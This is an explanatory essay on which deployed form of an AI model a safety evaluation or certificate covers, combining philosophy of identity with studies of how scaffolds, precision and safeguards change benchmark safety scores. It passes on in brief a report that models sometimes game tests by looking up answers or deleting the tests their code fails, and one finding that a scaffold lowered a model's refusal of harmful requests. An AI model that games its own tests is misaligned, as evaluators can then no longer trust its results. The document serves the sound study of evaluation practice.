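# Which AI system a safety evaluation or certificate refers to when one model is deployed in many forms

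## One set of weights, many products

A safety evaluation tests one particular form of an AI system, but companies rarely sell a model in only one form. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that it would offer the model of that name through several ChatGPT subscriptions, its own programming interface (API), and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon. Other firms build products on such services. All these products can behave differently even though they use the same trained model, yet evaluators and journalists usually report test results under the model's name alone. A reader who learns that "model M is safe" may therefore not know which form of M they tested, or how far the result holds for the others.

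### How a model becomes a product

Training produces a large file of numbers called weights. Together with the model's architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, the weights determine what output the model computes from a given input. For a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for every word fragment that might come next. Other software then picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The rule for picking is chosen separately from the weights. The temperature setting, for instance, controls how often the software picks a less probable fragment.

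The same weights can also be stored at several levels of numerical precision. A quantised variant stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory and money and slightly changes the calculation. *About tensor types and model variants* gives the example of Llama-3-8B, which Red Hat's catalogue can list at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The model's roughly eight billion weights then take up about 16, 8 and 4 gigabytes. Red Hat describes the 4-bit copy as the lightest and less accurate, and treats all three as variants of the same base model.

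A host is the company whose computers run the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, many hosts may offer it, and customers do not always choose which one they use. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains that the service spreads requests across the available hosts by default, ordering the hosts by price. Hosts may run the model at different precisions, though a customer can restrict requests to particular precisions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that different hosts may serve the same model "with materially different capabilities". It asks evaluators to record the host and whatever they know about its settings.

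*Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, reports that when several open models were given the same science questions through different hosts, every model's score varied by host. Some of the variation came from timeouts, refused connections and cut-off answers, which Epoch AI counted as wrong. The scores therefore reflect these faults as well as the quality of the models' answers, but customers encounter the faults too. In one case, a host did not receive the correct setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much working the model does before it answers, and the low, medium and high settings performed alike.

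A product adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's messages), a scaffold and safeguards to the running model. A scaffold, which benchmark makers call a harness, is software that splits up tasks, calls tools such as a search engine, manages memory and feeds the results back to the model. Safeguards are the classifiers, filters and access rules that block or alter some requests and answers. In *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), the Singapore AI Safety Institute compares the model to an engine and the system to the complete product around it. It notes that a general model that invents things may invent a historical fact, while a shop's chatbot with the same fault may invent a refund policy, and an agent that can issue refunds may issue a wrong one.

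Different parties control the parts of a deployed system. The developer trains the weights and usually adds a first layer of instructions and safeguards, the host chooses the precision and hardware, the application builder writes a system prompt and a scaffold, and the user adds preferences and the request. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that each party can generally see and change only what it manages, so typically nobody observes the whole system. They imagine an employee telling his company's mental-health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside supplier's classifier labels the case a crisis, and the language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The process ends with a formal report, although the employee was only having a moment of stress.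 An auditor who tested only the language model would have found nothing wrong with it.

### The 120 configurations of model M

Suppose hosts offer a hypothetical model, M, at three precisions: 16, 8 and 4 bits. Builders run it with five system prompts: one each for a bank's help desk, a school tutor, a pharmacy and a programming assistant, plus an empty one. M runs in four scaffolds: plain chat, chat with document search, an agent that writes and runs code, and an agent that operates a web browser. Safeguards come at two levels, a full set for the public and a reduced set for vetted customers. A configuration is one combination of these four choices. If every combination is available, M has 3 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 120 configurations, even with the sampling settings held fixed.

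Suppose an evaluator tests M at 16 bits, with the empty prompt, in plain chat, with full safeguards. She has observed how one configuration answered one list of questions on one day. Of the other 119 configurations, 10 differ from hers in one part, 35 in two, 50 in three and 24 in all four. The pharmacy's product runs at 4 bits with its own prompt, document search and full safeguards, so it differs from hers in three parts.

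She could run fewer tests by testing only the ten nearest neighbours, measuring the effect of each change by itself, and adding up the effects to predict the rest. That works only if the changes do not interact. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports a small real version of the grid. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, in two harnesses and at six settings of reasoning effort, which gave twelve scores. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves, and scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across the effort settings. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and scores there ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%. The second range is narrower partly because a score of 97% has little room to rise. Even so, an evaluator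 who had measured the effect of reasoning effort in one harness would have predicted it badly in the other.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, found that a scaffold's effect depended on the model. They compared 180 transcripts from three models in four scaffolds, ranging from a plain chatbot to a prompt telling the model to help users check its answers. That prompt raised one model's score for such help to the top of their scale but had no measurable effect on another's.

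Testing every deployed form of a model would remove the need to predict results for untested forms, but it would be expensive. ARC Prize's twelve runs cost about $359,000 in total. At the same average, 120 runs would cost about $3.6 million for a single benchmark.

### Results, system cards and certificates

An evaluation result is a record of what a configuration did on certain tasks under a certain scoring method. Canada's industry department, ISED, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. The interval concerns how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. It has no bearing on other configurations, and a longer list of questions would narrow the interval without changing that. ISED accordingly asks evaluators to state the version, the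 temperature and the prompts along with the score. As users of such reports, NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, names business decision-makers, procurement specialists and the engineers who build the model into other products. (NIST is the standards agency of the United States.)

Press coverage compared Astra's score of 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology news site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and the older model's from the Standard harness, and admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison without mentioning this. Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%, still far above 7.8%, so the reported gap reflected changes in both the model and the scaffold.

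In a system card, a developer describes a new model, reports many evaluation results, sets out the safeguards and explains why it judged the release acceptable. The results in one card may come from different configurations, because evaluators have reason to switch the safeguards off when measuring a dangerous skill and leave them on when measuring refusals. Customers, regulators and reporters mostly take the developer's overall judgement from the card, and that judgement is about the release as a whole.

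A certificate is a statement by a certifying body, normally independent of the developer, that a named object met stated requirements. Buyers rely on it instead of reading the tests, so the description of the object, including its boundary and version, matters more than in the other two documents. Certifiers of security products call this object the target of evaluation. If the pharmacy's product falls outside the boundary, the certificate may be correct and still give the pharmacy no assurance.

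Testing programmes already differ in what they evaluate. The International Network wrote its guidance for automated tests of AI models. For ARIA, NIST (2025) instead evaluates applications, which its glossary defines as systems based on generative AI to which the agency has API access.

### What "can" and "safe" claim

"M can do X" and "M is safe" look alike as sentences. Each has three possible readings:

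- One configuration: the form of M that the evaluator tested did X, or behaved safely.
- Some configuration: at least one of the 120 does X, or behaves safely.
- Every configuration: all 120 do X, or all 120 behave safely.

When people say that a model has a capability, they mostly mean that some configuration of it does. If M at 16 bits, with the programming prompt and the code-running scaffold, finds a security flaw in a piece of software, that one success shows that the weights can find such flaws in the right configuration, even if the other 119 configurations fail. The success has to be genuine, and the International Network lists ways in which models score without solving the task, such as looking up the answers online or removing the tests that their code fails. One success also does not establish how often the configuration would succeed again.

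Calling M safe with respect to X usually means that no configuration of M does X. One harmful result refutes that claim, but a clean result from one configuration leaves the other 119 unexamined. Similarly, a low score on a capability test in one configuration doesn't rule out a higher score in another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports scores about three times as high after the company retained the model's reasoning and let the software condense long conversations. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number. Still, if the low score had come from a test for a dangerous skill, a reader who took it as the limit of what the weights could do would have been wrong.

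Critics sometimes dismiss a harmful result because the tester's prompt encouraged the behaviour. This is a good objection to the claim that an ordinary product built on M behaves that way, but not to the claim that some configuration of M does, because every configuration includes some input that steers the model.

Testing alone cannot show that even one configuration never produces a given behaviour, because the software picks words partly by chance. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* on each independent trial, the probability of seeing none in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A fault that occurs in 1% of answers would therefore go unseen in about 5% of such tests.

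A simple formula makes explicit what developers tend to report as a model's capability score:

φ_reported(M) ≈ max φ(s), taken over all s in S(M)

Here S(M) is the set of all possible systems built on M, and φ(s) is the score of a system *s* in that set. Developers adjust prompts, sampling settings and the number of attempts until the score stops rising, so the published figure approximates the highest score of any system in S(M). Nobody can search the whole set, so the figure is not exact. The purpose of a test also narrows the set. For example, a test of arithmetic would normally exclude systems with a calculator.

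The formula suits the "some" reading of capability. A search can only find a value at or below the true maximum, so the reported score is a lower bound on what M can do. For a dangerous skill, the reader needs an upper bound instead. For a safety score, on which higher is better, the claim that M is safe in every configuration concerns the minimum over S(M), so publishing the best score a developer could obtain would not support it. Outside the example, S(M) is not limited to 120 members. Builders write new prompts and scaffolds every day, so a claim about every configuration needs either an argument that the differences do not matter or a rule about which configurations the developer will allow.

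### Which object a result belongs to

One response is to give up on the model as the object of safety tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) contains a recommendation that evaluators treat the intended model, prompt and scaffold together as the target. Vishwarupe and colleagues offer an argument for something similar. They describe two clinical advice services with identical weights. Asked about a drug interaction, one service passes on the model's first answer, and the other has a scaffold that makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it commits itself. Deployed behaviour, they write, is a function of three things:

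behaviour = *f*(weights, scaffolding, context of use)

Tests of the weights alone cannot determine the behaviour unless the other two are fixed or make no difference.

Model-level testing is still useful despite this argument. Epoch AI recommends a standardised scaffold for comparing models, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute concedes that system results are hard to compare across deployments. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports a consensus among the International Network's members that evaluators should test systems, but says that how to do so remains an open question. Where a system ends also depends partly on who is looking at it. Neumann and Singh observe that an outside auditor sees a content-moderation service as a whole application, while a developer who builds it into something larger sees it as a single component.

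A result for M could therefore refer to the weights, to one quantised variant of them, to a single configuration, to whatever users reach under the name M this month, or to a class of configurations that someone has shown to be alike in the relevant respect. The pharmacist who reads that M passed its safety tests needs to know which of these the result refers to and what justifies applying it to another. If she hears that her product runs "the same model" that the evaluator tested, she still needs to know whether that means the same weights file, the same configuration, or only the same name.

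## What "the same model" means: sortal concepts and relative identity

In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke imagined that the soul of a prince, with all its memories, moved into the body of a cobbler. He thought the result would be the same person as the prince but not the same man. The question "Is it him?" is therefore ambiguous until the speaker says whether it is about the person or the man. The pharmacist's question about whether her product runs the same model that the evaluator tested is ambiguous in a similar way, because the answer may be "yes" for the trained model but "no" for the configuration. Philosophers after Locke studied what a speaker must add to "the same" to make such questions definite, and they still disagree about what follows from the answers.

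### Counting the forms of M

The German logician Gottlob Frege made the related point in 1884 that nobody can count things without knowing which kind of thing to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* illustrates this with playing cards, which can be counted as one deck or as fifty-two cards.

The count for the hypothetical model M depends on the concept in the same way. There is one trained model, but there are three weights files, one for each precision, and 120 configurations. If M were as large as Llama-3-8B, there would also be about eight billion individual weights. All these totals are correct because each is a count of a different kind of thing.

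A sortal concept specifies what kind of thing something is, and so how to count things of that kind and recognise one of them again. Locke coined the word from "sort". The simplest test is grammatical. We ask how many ice cubes someone wants but how much water, so "ice cube" is a sortal and "water" is not. Many philosophers think this test is not enough. "Red thing" has a plural, but the top half of a red thing is also a red thing, and so is the top half of that, so a count would never end. Some therefore require that a sortal not apply to the parts of the things it applies to.

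"AI system" does poorly on this last test. One person's whole system can be part of someone else's, as with Neumann and Singh's content-moderation service, so "How many AI systems does the pharmacy run?" may have no definite answer until someone draws a boundary. "Configuration" does better because a configuration includes every setting by definition. The settings left after removing the safeguards are therefore not a smaller configuration.

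Some sortals, such as "kitten", apply to a thing for only part of its existence. The philosopher David Wiggins calls these phase sortals in *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity* (1967). In his example, a boy named John Doe grows up to be Lord Mayor of London. Wiggins argues that the mayor *was* that same boy, though he is no longer a boy, and that calling him the same human being but not the same boy confuses tenses. "Release candidate" is a phase sortal for weights. If a developer releases a candidate's weights unchanged, a test of the candidate was a test of the weights that customers now use, although the developer may have changed the system prompt or the safeguards since the test.

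### Identity criteria

An identity criterion states when x and y, both of some kind K, are one and the same K. It has the general form:

x and y are the same K if and only if R(x, y)

The relation R differs from kind to kind. For sets, R is the relation of having the same members. The set of even prime numbers and the set whose only member is 2 are therefore the same set, although the two descriptions differ. Possible criteria for the forms of M look like this:

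| Kind K | x and y are the same K if and only if | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | they come from the same training run, at whatever precision | 1 |
| Weights file | they consist of the same bits in the same order | 3 |
| Configuration | they agree in weights, precision, prompt, scaffold, safeguards and sampling settings | 120 |

The philosopher Peter Strawson, who helped revive the word "sortal" in the 1950s, for a time required the right-hand side of such criteria to avoid the notion of identity or apply it only to the parts of the things in question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on sortals, numbers and sets can meet this standard, but physical objects probably cannot. The rows for files and configurations come close, since they refer only to bits and settings. The row for trained models relies on "the same training run", and if a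 developer stops training, changes the data and resumes, it may be unclear whether that was one run or two.

R must also be an equivalence relation. This means that everything bears R to itself; if x bears R to y, then y bears R to x; and if x bears R to y and y bears R to z, then x bears R to z. "Behaves about the same as" fails the last condition. Suppose a certifier treats two configurations as the same when their test scores differ by at most one point. A configuration that scores 81 then counts as the same as one that scores 80 and as one that scores 82, but those two do not count as the same as each other.

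A long series of small updates exploits this failure. Suppose a product starts as the evaluator's configuration, and its builder changes the precision in the first month, the system prompt in the second, the scaffold in the third and the safeguards in the fourth. Each version differs from the one before in a single part, yet the last differs from the tested configuration in all four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) describes a repair for puzzles of this shape, which is to compare everything with a fixed reference z:

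x and y are the same relative to z if x and y each differ from z in at most one part

If z is the tested configuration, this rule admits z and its ten nearest neighbours, 11 configurations out of 120, and a series of small changes cannot add any more. The limit of one part is artificial, as the entry concedes, and a practical rule would look at the kind and degree of change. It would also take measurement or argument to establish whether the 11 behave alike.

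A criterion may settle how many things of a kind exist at one time (synchronic identity) without settling which of them existed earlier (diachronic identity). The usual example is the ship of Theseus. Its owner gradually replaces every plank, while somebody else collects the old planks and rebuilds the ship from them. There are now two ships, but philosophers dispute which is the original. Similarly, a provider could replace a chatbot's parts one at a time while keeping its name, and a customer could rebuild the first version from weights and prompts she saved. Which chatbot the evaluator tested then depends on the sortal, because the customer has the same configuration but the provider has the same service, if "service" means something a company runs continuously under one name.

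### Types and copies

The sentence "the cat sat on the mat" contains six words or five, depending on whether "the" counts twice. Philosophers say it contains six word tokens, which are the particular marks on the page, and five word types, which the marks are instances of. The count of three weights files for M was a count of types. If ten hosts each keep all three files on twenty servers, there are 600 copies, or tokens.

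Two copies of a model on different servers are alike in every bit but are still two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* calls this likeness qualitative identity, which comes in degrees. Two poodles, for example, have more of it than a poodle and a Great Dane. Numerical identity is the relation a thing has only to itself. "The same model" can mean either kind of identity, so a salesman who says that two products run the same model may mean only that the models are very similar.

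An evaluator runs particular copies. A certificate that named only those copies would be of little use to the pharmacist, whose copy is on another machine. A certificate that names the type covers every exact copy, but the certifier then needs a reason to believe that what she observed in one copy holds in the others. She has a good reason for a model's answers in a fixed configuration, because all the copies specify the same calculation and differences between machines add only small rounding errors. She has no such reason when the property depends on where a copy is. How easily a thief could steal the weights depends on the security of the building and the server, and the timeouts that Epoch AI observed depended on the host. So a certificate for behaviour can often name a type, but a certificate for protection against theft has to name particular copies or the premises that hold them.

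### Geach's relative identity

The British philosopher Peter Geach agreed that "the same" is incomplete without a sortal, but also held that x and y can be the same F and yet different Gs, because there is no absolute identity relation behind the relative ones. One of his examples, which Wiggins quotes, is Cleopatra's Needle, the stone obelisk in London. If fog erodes the stone and repairers replace it with concrete, the Needle is still the same landmark but not the same stone. In another example from the debate, a petitioner returns to an office and sees the same official as last time, although a different man now holds the post.

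Geach's best-known argument concerns a cat, Tibbles, sitting alone on a mat. Tibbles has at least 1,000 hairs. For each hair, consider the whole cat except that hair. If somebody plucked the hair out, what remained would clearly be a cat, and plucking a hair does not create a cat, so it must have been a cat already. Counting the whole cat, there are then at least 1,001 overlapping lumps of tissue on the mat, each of them a cat, though we would ordinarily count only one cat. Geach concluded that they are different lumps but the same cat. Critics can avoid this conclusion by holding that no proper part of a cat is itself a cat, which is the condition on sortals that "AI system" did not clearly meet.

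### The derivation from Leibniz's law

Wiggins accepts half of Geach's position. When someone asserts that a is b, he thinks, it is always right to ask "the same what?", since nobody can pick out a thing or follow it through time except as a thing of some kind. But he denies that different sortals can give conflicting answers. His argument uses Leibniz's law, according to which whatever is true of a thing is true of anything identical with it. In outline it runs:

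1. Assume that a is the same F as b.
2. Assume also that a is a G.
3. By Leibniz's law, if a is the same F as b, then whatever is true of a is true of b.
4. Every G is the same G as itself, so a is the same G as a.
5. "Is the same G as a" is therefore true of a.
6. By steps 1, 3 and 5, it is true of b as well, so b is the same G as a.

Hence a and b cannot be the same F and different Gs. The argument is valid, so Geach has to reject a premise, and he rejects step 3. Leibniz's law usually begins "if a = b", with no sortal. Applying it to "a is the same F as b" assumes that sameness under a sortal implies plain identity, which Geach thinks does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on sortals notes that Wiggins knew this and offered the derivation to locate the disagreement.

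Wiggins also has reasons for keeping step 3. Leibniz's law distinguishes identity from other equivalence relations, such as being the same size. Without the law, we would need another principle to explain why we may normally reason from "this is the woman I met" and "the woman I met is a doctor" to "this is a doctor", and Wiggins thinks such a principle is extremely hard to formulate. He kept this view in later work, but in *Sameness and Substance Renewed* he allows that the question will stay open until his opponents develop an account of individuation as complete as his own.

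Leibniz's law applies to things, not to their names. "Hesperus" has eight letters and "Phosphorus" has ten, although both name Venus. Similarly, if a firm sells one configuration under two brand names and a certificate lists only the first, the product sold under the second name has still passed the test, because it is the product the evaluator tested.

### Two products that share weights

Suppose the pharmacy switches its product, b, from the 4-bit file to the 16-bit file. Product b now uses the same weights file as product a, the plain chat product that the evaluator tested, but it still has its own system prompt and a document search. The evaluator found that product a reliably warned users about dangerous drug combinations, but nobody has run that test on product b.

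If F is "weights file" and G is "product", step 1 of the derivation becomes "a is the same weights file as b", and step 6 becomes "b is the same product as a", which is false. Since a passed the test, steps 1 and 3 also directly imply that b did. At least one step must be wrong, and the two philosophers would reject different steps.

On Wiggins's principles, step 1 is false, because a product is not a weights file. The two products are distinct, and the file is a component of both. "They run the same weights" means that the file in a is identical with the file in b. Leibniz's law applies to the file, so if the file in a holds eight billion weights, the file in b does too. But product a, not the file, passed the test. To reach a conclusion about b, the pharmacist needs a reason to credit the success to the file and another to expect the file to behave as well inside b, and Leibniz's law supplies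 neither.

Geach could keep step 1 and reject step 3. On his view, a and b are the same weights but different products, so it does not follow that b passed. But he cannot reject every such inference. If two things are the same dog and one is a Dalmatian, the other must be a Dalmatian too. He therefore needs a restricted version of Leibniz's law specifying which properties carry over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relative identity, which is sympathetic to him, acknowledges that philosophers have done little systematic work on such a version.

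The entry does supply a general test. Call two whole numbers congruent if their difference is a multiple of 3. The numbers 2 and 11 are congruent, but 2 is even and 11 is odd, so evenness does not carry over from a number to those congruent with it. Leaving a remainder of 2 after division by 3 does carry over. In general, R preserves a property φ if φ spreads through each group of things that R connects:

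for all x and y, if R(x, y), then φ(x) if and only if φ(y)

Let R be "runs the same weights file as". Forty of M's configurations run the 16-bit file (5 prompts × 4 scaffolds × 2 levels of safeguards). If one of them has eight billion weights, all forty do. A drug test result for one holds for the rest only if all forty pass or all forty fail, and testing one cannot establish that. In ARC Prize's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored above 90% in one harness but not in the other, although the weights were the same.

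Some properties apply to every configuration if they apply to one, because they concern the whole group. If one of the forty configurations can find security flaws, then all forty use a weights file that can find security flaws in at least one configuration. Evidence of a dangerous capability in one product therefore readily applies to the others, at least as a fact about their shared weights, but a clean safety result does not.

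On Wiggins's theory, an evaluator needs a rule of this form to carry a property from a product to its component and then to another product. On Geach's, she needs one to carry it directly from product to product. Under either theory, she has to name the relation R and the property φ, and give grounds for thinking that φ carries over between things related by R.

### Objections to Geach and the replies

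Most philosophers side with Wiggins that identity is absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Michael Burke, who wrote in 1994 that relativist theories had little support and doubted that they were consistent, well motivated, or about identity at all. The entry replies that relative identity is consistent if absolute identity also exists, because relations such as congruence already behave as the theory requires, and the derivation shows only a conflict with the unrestricted form of Leibniz's law. It cites Tibbles and similar puzzles, which the standard view has trouble with, as motivation for the theory.

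The doubt about whether these relations are identity is more serious here. Geach invented the word "surman" for a man considered as the bearer of his surname, so that two men called Jones would be the same surman. Calling them the same surman but different men has the form "same F, different G", but only restates that they share a surname. Defenders of relative identity reply that real cases use a noun for a kind of thing, such as "dog", while "surman" is a disguised noun for a property. By that standard, two products with the same weights are closer to the two Joneses, because a product has weights roughly as a man has a surname. "Product a is the same weights as product b" is also hardly English. Wiggins's description, in which two products share one component, is more natural.

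Geach's theory does better with copies. It allows two stored copies to be the same weights file but different copies. The philosopher John Perry objected in 1970 to claims of this form about word types and tokens. He argued that if the first half of such a claim states an identity, its terms must refer to types, while those in the second half must refer to tokens, so no pair of things is both the same and different. The entry replies that Perry assumes what he needs to prove, namely that a relation must satisfy Leibniz's law in full to count as identity. It adds that Geach's account is simpler. On that account people buy and read books, and any copy of a book is the same book as any other copy, so there is no need for the book itself as a further object besides its copies. Engineers do talk this way when they say they downloaded the model. Still, Perry's reading suits certificates better,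 because it requires the writer to say whether "the file" means the type or the copy on one server.

Geach denied that absolute identity exists, and his argument depends on what a language's vocabulary can distinguish. If a language described people only by their income, its speakers could not tell apart two people who earn the same amount, so "has the same income as" would function as "is identical with". Geach argued that we can never show that our own word "identical" means more than "indistinguishable in our vocabulary". A leaderboard that lists only model names and scores is limited in the same way. It has one row for M and does not distinguish the 120 configurations. If its makers add columns for harness and precision, that row becomes several.

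The entry on relative identity objects that the richer vocabulary only reveals a difference that was there all along, since we could not describe the situation without assuming that there were two people, or 120 configurations, to confuse. The American philosopher W. V. Quine suggested reading the poorer language as being about income groups instead of people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on identity explains. The leaderboard's row would then be about the whole group of configurations. That reading is coherent, but it goes beyond the evidence, since the row's score usually comes from a single configuration.

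### What a chatbot user talks to

A recent debate in the philosophy of mind asks the "same what?" question about chatbots. When a user talks to a language model, what exactly is on the other side of the conversation? Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss these candidates:

- the model, which is the abstract function that the architecture and weights define;
- a physical instance, which is a piece of hardware running the model;
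- a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware;
- a thread, which is a series of virtual instances that take over the conversation from one another, possibly with different models;
- a persona, which is a stable character, such as the helpful assistant, that a model can adopt.

Hardware is an unpromising way to identify what a user is talking to, because successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in different states, and one processor may serve many conversations at once. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to threads, which are virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch replies that a lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because too little connects one step of the calculation with the next. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*,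 a forum post, compares Chalmers's virtual entity to a retailer's online shopping cart, which is real and lasting even though it runs on machines all over the world.

Beckmann and Butlin argue against Birch by pointing to the intermediate results that a model stores as it processes a text and uses to produce each later word. In one experiment, they took a conversation in which a model had drifted into describing itself as a conscious being, and altered only the stored results from its own earlier turns. Asked ten times who it was, the model answered each time that it was a "ghost in the machine" with the original stored results, and a language model with the altered ones. They call these findings preliminary. They also argue against Chalmers that a conversation which switches models has two successive minds, because the new model cannot use the old one's stored results and has to build its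 own from the transcript. If the persona changes completely partway through, they think there is a case for counting two minds even when the model stays the same.

Other writers distinguish the character from the model. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations (2026)* treats characters as real but locates them in the conversation, where a user and one or more models sustain them together. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, starts from how users recognise an unfamiliar answer as typical of Claude, Anthropic's model, and compares this to recognising David Gilmour's guitar style in a solo one has never heard. Another model can write like Claude, just as another guitarist can play in Gilmour's style, so even reliable recognition of the character would not show that the user had met the same individual again.

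A certifier cannot use any of these answers to determine what her certificate covers. If Chalmers is right, a million conversations with the pharmacy's product have a million interlocutors, but the certifier still has one configuration to examine. On his view, a single conversation that passes between two models has one interlocutor, but it involves two configurations, each of which may need its own tests. The persona view can make the opposite mistake and group together products that a certifier must keep apart, since the same helpful assistant may appear in the bank's help desk, the school tutor and the pharmacy. A criterion designed for AI systems as artefacts is closer to her purpose. One example is Ferrario's, which Loi mentions and which compares how trustworthy two systems are in their context.

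Safeguards show most clearly that identifying the mind does not settle what a certificate covers. A filter that blocks dangerous answers after the model has written them is not part of the model, the virtual instance or the persona. Two products could therefore offer the same kind of interlocutor, with the same weights and character, while only one had the filter. A certifier who had decided which of the five candidates is the mind would still have to state whether the certified product included the filter.

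## The same models in different scaffolds

Before an evaluator applies a safety result to another product with the same weights, she needs reason to think that the scaffold does not affect the result. She can test this by asking one model the same questions in several scaffolds. David Gringras of Harvard University did this with six models in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (revised 1 October 2026).

### Six models run in four ways

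The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, in the versions that customers could reach in February 2026. As a baseline, Gringras sent each question straight to the model. He then ran the questions in three scaffolds:

- ReAct: the model reasons and calls tools in turn, for up to five rounds. It had a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search that covered only the prompt.
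- Multi-agent: the model drafts an answer, a second call to the same model criticises the draft for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first may then revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into smaller ones, separate "worker" calls answer these, and a last call combines their answers.

"Safe" meant something different on each of the four benchmarks. BBQ has 800 questions that test for social bias, and TruthfulQA has 817 that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A third set of 500 requests, from XSTest and OR-Bench, contains 125 that a model should refuse and 375 that it should answer. In the last 500 questions, which test for sycophancy, a user describes himself and his opinions, and a safe answer does not simply agree with him.

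The full grid produced 62,808 answers. Gringras discarded 2,696 of them, leaving 60,112. The discarded answers included 2,000 sycophancy answers that he had requested from Gemini 3 Pro but that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

He registered his hypotheses and statistical tests publicly before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result afterwards. He listed his later departures from the plan, such as adding the Mistral model. Under the plan, a scaffold counted as equivalent to direct access only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely between −2 and +2 percentage points. This is stricter than failing to find a difference, because a small or noisy experiment can miss even a large one.

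### Average effects and the models behind them

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe with direct access, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14 questions. The other two scaffolds met the standard for equivalence with direct access.

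However, they passed the 2-point test only on average. When Gringras applied it to each scaffold on each benchmark, only 4 of the 12 combinations passed. The multi-agent scaffold raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer.

A follow-up experiment suggests the critic's instructions can cause losses of this kind. Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the wording of the review prompts. A demanding review for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models by 2.3 to 22.0 points, largely because the models more often said the answer could not be determined when it could. A demanding review for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six. So a few sentences in the prompts can make two scaffolds with the same structure have different effects.

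Map-reduce also had mixed effects. It lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points and the BBQ score by roughly 8, left the average sycophancy score almost unchanged, and raised the score for handling requests by 8.4. On this last measure, GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests, but Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful ones, 83.2% instead of 94.4%.

The models differed at least as much as the benchmarks:

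| Model | Safe answers, direct access | Change under map-reduce | Non-sycophantic answers, direct access | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 points | 49.0% | −16.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 34.6% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 42.5% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 32.2% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | no data | no data |
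| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 | 11.0% | +18.8 |

On the sycophancy questions, the five changes nearly cancel out and leave an average gain of 0.4 points. Map-reduce makes a large difference for both Opus 4.6 and Llama 4, which a buyer who knew only the average could not tell. Opus 4.6 also falls in the ranking, from least sycophantic of the five under direct access to third under map-reduce, behind GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2.

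One possible cause is how each model splits the question into smaller ones. Opus 4.6 copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the smaller questions for 50.4% of the items, and Llama 4 did so for 25.8%. When Opus 4.6 copied them, 18.7% of its final answers were non-sycophantic, compared with 46.0% when it did not. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the two groups contain different questions, so the copying may not have caused the worse answers.

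He also estimated that the type of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The choice of benchmark was bound to explain a good deal of the variation because the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, with average scores under direct access running from 33.8% on sycophancy to 90.8% on BBQ. The scaffold can still matter to a buyer, since one that helps one model and harms another can have a small average effect.

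Gringras also estimates how reliably one combined safety score could rank models. The estimate is 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. An earlier summary of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, from February 2026, gave the figure as 0.00 and called combined scores unreliable. The revised interval is too wide to show whether combined scores are reliable.

### How map-reduce loses the answer options

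All the benchmarks except the set of requests are multiple-choice tests. Suppose a question in the style of BBQ describes an older and a younger man who apply for the same job, and asks which of them is bad with computers. The options are the older man, the younger man and "cannot be determined". The last is correct, because the passage does not mention computers. Under map-reduce, the model handles the question in three steps:

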